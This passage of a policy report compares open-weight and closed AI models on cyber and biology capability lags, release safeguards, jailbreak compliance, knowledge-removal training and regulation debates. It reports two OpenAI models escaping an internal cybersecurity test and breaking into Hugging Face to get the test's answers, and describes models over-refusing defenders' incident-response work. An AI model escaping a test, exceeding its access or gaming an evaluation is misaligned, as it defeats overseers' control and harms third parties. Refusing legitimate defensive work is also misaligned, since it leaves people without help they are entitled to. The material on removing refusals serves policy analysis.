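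A fixed line should not last forever, though. The Commission acknowledged in its 2024 document that its classification may change as society adapts to more advanced models. A regulator could drop a cyber test once software companies had fixed the kinds of flaws it covered and most users had installed the updates. For biological weapons, the wait would probably be much longer. In both cases, better defences would justify relaxing the rule, but the arrival of a stronger model would not.

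## How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier affects how many open-weight models a moving threshold exempts. It also determines how long software companies and governments have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a skill that first appeared in a closed one. Estimates from 2026 put the lag at two to ten months, and most estimates for cyber skills fall between four and seven months.

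Researchers usually take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and measure the time between the two releases. The measured gap depends on which tests they use, how much effort they put into each model, and which closed models they include.

### UK AISI's cyber tests

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

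The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

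The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before GLM-5.2, got about as far.

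DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the cyber frontier even when it came out. The range of four to seven months therefore fits the best open model of the time better than it fits DeepSeek's. UK AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has only a few such networks. A stalled run could mean that the model lacked a hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

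At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs help a lot if the model occasionally gets past the step where it usually stalls, but they are no use if it always stalls there.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines many tests into one score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

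p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p). At 50% the odds are 1, so 400 more points raise them to 10, which is a chance of 10/11, or about 91%. The effect on the chance itself depends on the starting point:

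| Chance of solving a task | Odds | Odds with 400 more points | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 99% |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task. That is nearly right for tasks a model almost always fails, but if a model already solves a task half the time, its probability can at most double.

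In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. DeepSeek scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek corresponds to about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

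CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a 95% margin of error of 28 points. The frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, so an error that large would change the lag by only about two weeks.

The choice of tests affects the estimated lag much more. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, which alone would suggest almost no lag. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

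GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's July assessment. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The cyber result agrees with UK AISI's results on short tasks. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

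### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran together shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. One test, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to build an attack that exploits it. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

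| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3's score of zero is unlikely to be bad luck. A model that achieves code execution on 7% of such tasks would fail all 41 only about one time in 20, and the leading models succeeded on almost half. But all 41 tasks involve flaws in the same piece of software, so the result is weaker evidence about K3's ability to attack other programs.

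K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. The two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten.

On this network, the lag was therefore less than four months if measured to an open model's first success, but longer if measured to reliable success. An attacker who can retry after failing may care more about the shorter lag. UK AISI and CAISI caution that the simulated network has no active defenders, sets no penalty for triggering alarms, and contains a route that its designers built for an attacker to find.

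The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did worse on cyber tests than on general ones. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic's filters blocked advanced hacking requests, those outputs would have contained little about hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Moonshot closed much of the cyber gap within a few months. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on December 8 that K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted June model, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, a lag of about five months.

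The new networks have some ordinary protections, such as real-time antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the attack on one of them in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally good, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

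Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success.

In May, Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3's failure to achieve code execution on ExploitBench fits that estimate, but K3.1 Pro's results on the new networks suggest a slightly shorter lag. UK AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. The closed frontier has advanced since then, so even with a steady gap, people can now download a model that is much better at hacking than July's best open model.

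### Epoch AI and Raschka

*Open-weight models*, a page that collects work by the research group Epoch AI, puts open models an average of three months behind closed ones in general capability in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index.

Epoch compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. A four-month lag can mean a gap this large because the frontier moves in jumps. If a closed developer has just released a much stronger model, an open model can match the closed models of a few months ago and still be far behind the newest one.

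In Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3, then the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

The most recent general estimate is from December 3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparing models over time. On the day each model's weights came out, the lags were:

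- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 71 days
- **DeepSeek R1:** 130 days
- **Kimi K3:** 95 days
- **Kimi K3.1 Pro:** 64 days
- **Amazon's Ergo:** 175 days

These figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was closer to the frontier in July 2024 than K3 was two years later. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. But on Raschka's index, R1 was further behind than either Kimi model. Claims that open models are catching up therefore depend on the tests and dates compared.

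By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. An open model's lag grows by a day every day after its release, because the closed model it matched keeps getting older. Launch-day comparisons therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
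| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo | General | About 6 months |
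| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

**Public and private tests.** The LessWrong post found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are the better guide because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score better than they would on new ones. In CAISI's evaluation, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, but by 34 on the private PortBench.

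CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, while K3.1 Pro seems further behind on cyber than overall. A regulator therefore cannot infer how far a model trails on cyber from how far it trails overall. Biology is even harder to judge because there are fewer published results. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

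**Token limits.** If UK AISI had stopped its network runs at a lower token limit, GLM-5.2 would have appeared to match Opus 4.6 and to trail closed models by only four months. Opus 4.6 pulled ahead with the larger budget. The limit made no such difference on the short tasks, where the open models still matched the same closed ones when the institute allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

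The measured gap depends partly on how testers set up each model. UK AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Attackers can spend months improving a model they have downloaded, so it may trail by less in practice than in a quick test. To measure American models' full ability, CAISI also switched off their outer filters, which ordinary customers cannot do.

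**Which closed models count.** Raschka includes only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. UK AISI's December comparison uses the restricted Mythos 5. Counting from the day a developer first had a capability internally would make every lag longer. That would help show how far ahead the American companies are, but it would overstate how much time defenders have, because they can't prepare with a model they don't have.

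### What defenders can do with the time

The lag gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. UK AISI calls this window short. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the agencies no longer believed that governments could keep these capabilities away from attackers.

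To estimate the window, defenders should count the days from a closed model's release until an open model matches it. Raschka measures lags backward, from each open model to the closed model it matched. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release because it matched Fable 5.1, but it also passed the older Fable 5. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 came out around June 9, so an open model took up to 148 days, or almost five months, to reach its level. The window for a particular capability can therefore be much longer than the headline lag.

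Anthropic tried to use the lag between closed and open models to give defenders a head start. It announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives GLM-5.3 as an example of a model with similar abilities that has since reached attackers. Z.ai published its weights in late August, between four and five months after the Mythos Preview announcement.

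Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, since six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release is January or February, earlier than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting its restricted release as a success and a Chinese competitor as dangerous. But GLM-5.3 could be useful to criminals even if it is less capable than Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, but OpenAI can still monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and block attackers. Axios took the quick catch-up as a sign that the defenders' head start was disappearing, which overstates how much of it they lost.

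Finding a flaw early protects people only once they install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether AI could exploit flaws before then. Firefox's maker publishes the code for its security fixes before it sends users the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords.

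Suppose a new closed model finds a flaw in hospital software on January 1. The software company takes 60 days to repair it, and the hospital takes another 90 to install the update, so the flaw isn't fixed at the hospital until May 31. If open models trail closed ones by seven months, the hospital installs the update two months before an open model can find the same flaw. If they trail by four months, attackers have a month to break in. Cutting the installation time from 90 days to 30 would protect the hospital in both cases.

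A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 became known as "Black October", and the people who respond to security incidents were reportedly strained. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this partly as the system working, since more people are now repairing flaws. Defenders may be making use of the time before open models catch up, but also finding flaws faster than organisations can install the updates.

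Governments should assume that open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by about four months, the short end of the estimates, because preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. They could give hospitals, banks and software maintainers early access to strong closed models, and pay for faster updates where organisations can't afford them. The same lag helps much less against biological weapons, where defences take far longer to build, so governments would have to use most of it to decide whether to let a developer publish the weights.

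## What release does to safeguards, attackers and defenders

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses every safeguard that depends on running the model for users. The refusals it trained into the model remain, but users can remove them cheaply. Researchers are trying to build models that never learn the most dangerous material, but so far they have had promising results only in small models. Defenders also gain from a release. In cybersecurity they may gain as much as attackers, but in biology attackers probably have the advantage because defences take so long to build.

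### Which safeguards survive

Developers protect closed models in several layers, and the effect of publication on each layer depends on who runs the model.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's service | User's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer decides | Host decides | None |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer decides | Host decides | User decides |
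| Trained refusals | Present | Present unless the host runs an altered version | Present until the user removes them |
| Knowledge left out in training | Missing from the model | Missing from the model | Missing until the user adds it |

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added separate systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model with that training but without those systems.

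Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web. A host could use Shieldstral to stop its customers from misusing another model, but an attacker running that model privately would leave Shieldstral out.

Changing how an open model behaves takes little expertise or money, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Many users can instead download an altered version from Hugging Face.

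### How often open models refuse

Tests of unaltered models are still useful because some people who might misuse a model won't bother to alter it. But these tests show only how easily someone can misuse a model by prompting it.

In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around refusals. American models complied with 8%, according to NIST.

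GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks much better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known browser flaw. Ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional refusals, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about 6% of the time. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when a request isn't openly malicious, and an attacker can easily leave out the motive. But security researchers also build attacks, to prove that a flaw is serious, so a developer that blocked all such requests would block the researchers too.

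GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail but didn't check accuracy, so some answers may have been useless. As in CAISI's hijacking tests, only the American models had filters, so the results reflect what users would encounter but can't be used to judge which company trained its model better.

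The nonprofit SaferAI reported a worse result for GLM-5.2, which refused none of its cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use means useful for both good and harm). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, The Next Web reports. SaferAI may have worded its tasks more like CAISI's browser tasks than like CAISI's openly malicious requests, which would explain most of the disagreement between the two groups on cyber.

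GLM-5.3 is more capable, and its refusals seem weak too. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be useful. Closed models aren't secure either. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that work across many kinds of request, though xAI and Google can at least fix these for every user.

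### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove what it knows. A sturdier approach is to remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon.

A language model drew up a list of technical terms from documents on risky biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The strictest filter removed the rest. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a second program to read the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. That program needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

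The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did badly on these questions but did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

Researchers also tried to restore the knowledge that had been filtered out of the models' training data by training the models on relevant text. The models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. When developers instead suppress knowledge after training, it usually comes back within a few hundred steps.

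A determined group could still get the computing power for such an attack. By the 6ND estimate, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or about nine hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. Resistance to that much training would put off casual users, but it is little evidence that the safeguards would withstand a group with money and expertise.

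The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a person supplied, for example through a search tool. Someone who already had the right scientific papers could still get help understanding them, while a novice who did not know what to look for would get less. Another safeguard, added after training, made supplied information harder to use. But no combination of defences the researchers tested held when they both supplied the information and retrained the model.

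More recent research tries to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting such text. Retraining it to match an unfiltered model on medical text took more than 20 times as much text as retraining a model that had only had its data filtered.

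If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has shown, an attacker would need about a week on one H100 and six billion tokens of text. Finding that much text on a narrow subject might be harder than paying for the chip, although the attacker could reuse documents.

Modular training would let a developer keep dangerous knowledge in a model for some users and remove it for others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. Training on virology text, for instance, changes only the virology module, which the developer can later delete.

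One training run with four modules gives 16 versions of the model, because each module can be present or absent. A company could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the full model to approved laboratories through its own service.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering a subject out of the training data, and resisted retraining about as well. The tests covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Getting around the protection became relatively harder as the models grew, but the largest had five billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, which is a weak guide to whether someone could use them in an attack.

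Filtering and GRAM both have to start before training. For models that already exist, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes adding new experts, moving the hazardous knowledge into them, and removing them before release. This would suit models like K3, which already consist of many experts. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that erasing knowledge after training without such a structure worked poorly whenever dangerous knowledge and ordinary skills shared the same weights, and concludes that this method "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

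All these methods seem better suited to biology than to cybersecurity. Most buyers of a coding model don't need it to explain how to make a biological virus spread more easily, but they want it to recognise and fix security flaws. Removing this ability would make the product worse, and defenders would lose a useful tool.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also use a worst-case test, which doesn't rely on refusals, to decide whether a model is safe to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025. It delayed the release in July, trained the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, and measured how dangerous the result was. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and published it. Özcan and colleagues report that other people have since published hundreds of versions without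 the refusals.

OpenAI had assumed that people would make those versions, so they don't show that the test failed. The standard OpenAI applied is weak because, as critics of the marginal-risk test point out, a comparison with existing models becomes easier to pass with every release. OpenAI also judged the result itself, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

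### The Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of open release often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the company relied on a Chinese open-weight model to investigate it.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploads and run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected login credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole operation in many thousands of small actions. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets.

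Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. To reconstruct the attack, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026) because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would otherwise have taken days. This also meant it did not have to send the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

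When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model the attacker had used. Three days later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks mentioned the case when he argued against limiting American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Sacks also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

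On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, which had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI had been running them with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, which they had guessed might be stored there.

The intrusion was therefore not a misuse of an open model, but it shows what highly capable models can do with their safeguards off, and anyone can run an open model that way. It also supports the claims that strict refusals can hinder people responding to an attack and that a model they can run themselves is valuable in an emergency. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready. Although its business depends on people sharing models, the company writes that the incident is "not an argument against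 safety measures on hosted models".

Closed developers can solve part of the problem by checking who their customers are. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. This works best for organisations that apply before an attack, but they still have to send sensitive data to another company.

The case for publishing the best cyber models is weaker. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in cyber skills, but it was good enough to analyse the log. Hugging Face could still have used it if a government had delayed the release of stronger open models.

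Sacks's argument is right for some tasks. If an open model does a job as well as a closed one, a refusal by the closed model inconveniences defenders and stops few attackers. But a refusal still helps when only the closed model can do the job, which is when the danger is greatest. Closed developers could therefore relax their refusals as open models catch up, while keeping strict limits on tasks that no open model can yet do.

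### Who gains more from a release

Z.ai argues that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source maintainers rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen report. Its precautions with GLM-5.3 were temporary. Selected security partners had two weeks to evaluate the model before the weights were released, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to find serious flaws but usually too short for everyone to install the fixes.

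Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can (The Next Web). Mythos Preview helped defenders while its weights stayed private, so defenders can benefit from a powerful model even if its weights are not published. The dispute is over whether the defenders excluded by restricted access would gain more from a release than the attackers who would also get the model.

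Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects attackers to have the advantage in biology, because they could work quickly with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready unusually fast, within about a year of the outbreak, but making and distributing enough for most of the world took much longer.

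Defenders will probably do worse in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that finds a software flaw has done much of the work of fixing it, whereas knowing how to make a virus more dangerous helps little in developing a vaccine. A software company can also send a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

The lag between closed and open models matters less when a defence takes longer than the lag to develop. Suppose a closed model becomes able to help a novice make a dangerous virus, an open model matches it six months later, and a defence takes two years. People would be exposed for 18 months even if work on the defence began the day testers discovered the problem and its developers guessed the right virus.

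Amodei's argument depends heavily on the materials being easy to get. A hacker needs little more than a computer, but someone making a virus needs equipment, ingredients and practical skill, and a model cannot fully supply these. Governments can therefore intervene at points that have no close equivalent in cybersecurity. For example, Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If screening works well, attackers may gain much less from an open model than Amodei fears. But screening would have to work in every country that sells DNA, and a single failure could be disastrous.

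The case for withholding weights therefore seems stronger for a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons than for one that is good at finding software flaws. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights is also more practical in biology than in software security, so a developer may be able to remove only that knowledge and release the rest of the model.

### Evidence of real misuse

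There is little public evidence of serious harm from open-weight models so far. In the South Korean bank breaches, the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but it is unclear how much the model helped. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an open-weight model. CAISI, SaferAI and Anthropic tested what models will do for an attacker, so their results don't show how attackers have used the models in practice.

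The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for open models than it would be for closed ones. Anthropic was able to discover an espionage campaign that used Claude because the attackers were using Anthropic's service. If they had run GLM-5.3 on rented chips, its developer, Z.ai, would have seen nothing. Victims may also be unable to tell whether an attacker used an open model. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack on its systems but could not work out whether the model was open or closed until OpenAI came forward.

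## Does a foreign release defeat the case for a domestic rule?

Opponents of AI rules in the United States have argued since at least 2024 that restricting American models is pointless because developers abroad will publish equivalents. They are right when a foreign developer has already published a model at least as capable as the American one, because people who might misuse the American model can use the foreign one instead. The argument is much weaker against rules for models stronger than any available for download, and it has little bearing on rules about how companies sell and use models.

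### From SB 1047 to Kimi K3

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test them for catastrophic risks and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In an August letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and called this "the worst time" for new burdens. A business coalition warned in a veto request, published by the trade association CCIA (2024), that the bill would help countries that might not follow the same rules.

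These were mainly warnings about competition. *What policy makers need to know about AI* offered evidence about substitutes, noting in June 2024 that two Chinese models, Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, were generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3, then one of the best American open models. But the essay also argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, so the Chinese models were probably substitutes for an American model that the bill would not have covered. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raised the question of whether Chinese open models would replace American ones that left the market, but did not answer it.

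Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 the following January. Andreessen Horowitz was right that Chinese developers were catching up quickly. But SB 1047 never took effect, so R1 is not evidence that such a law would have caused them to catch up.

Opponents of regulation nevertheless treated R1 as vindication. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz said R1 showed how "wrongheaded" the case for regulation had been, according to TechCrunch's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*. David Sacks, the White House adviser, used R1 to defend President Trump's repeal of President Biden's AI order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, quoted Sacks in testimony to a House subcommittee and urged Congress to override state AI laws.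 The subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act 15 months later, so he evidently did not conclude from R1 that the United States should leave frontier models unregulated.

R1 is better evidence against SB 1047's $100 million threshold than against having a domestic rule. The threshold could have missed R1 even if DeepSeek had been a Californian company, because DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for R1's base model.

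In June 2026, security experts cited a Chinese model to defend closed American ones. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised their letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, two days after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SC Media later counted 126 signatures. The signatories wrote that people could reproduce the finding behind the order with GPT-5.5, with Anthropic's older models, and "even" with Kimi 2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They added that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones.

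Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the unpublished research, described the narrow finding in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix the same code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes. If Kimi 2.7 could do this too, withdrawing Fable 5 because of the finding did not protect anyone.

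The signatories also argued that the order took "the best models" away from defenders. But if Fable 5 was better than Kimi 2.7, it could presumably also help attackers in ways Kimi could not. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. The signatories could answer that Fable 5's safeguards blocked attackers while letting defenders work, but that argument doesn't depend on what Moonshot has published. The signatories also accepted that the government could regulate models if it used scientific evaluations and democratic rule-making, gave companies time to fix problems, and restricted no more than necessary.

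Sacks returned to the argument on July 17, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He wrote that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for web development and was "at or near the frontier" on other tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He argued that Americans were meanwhile banning new data centres and pushing for federal approval of model releases, although the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

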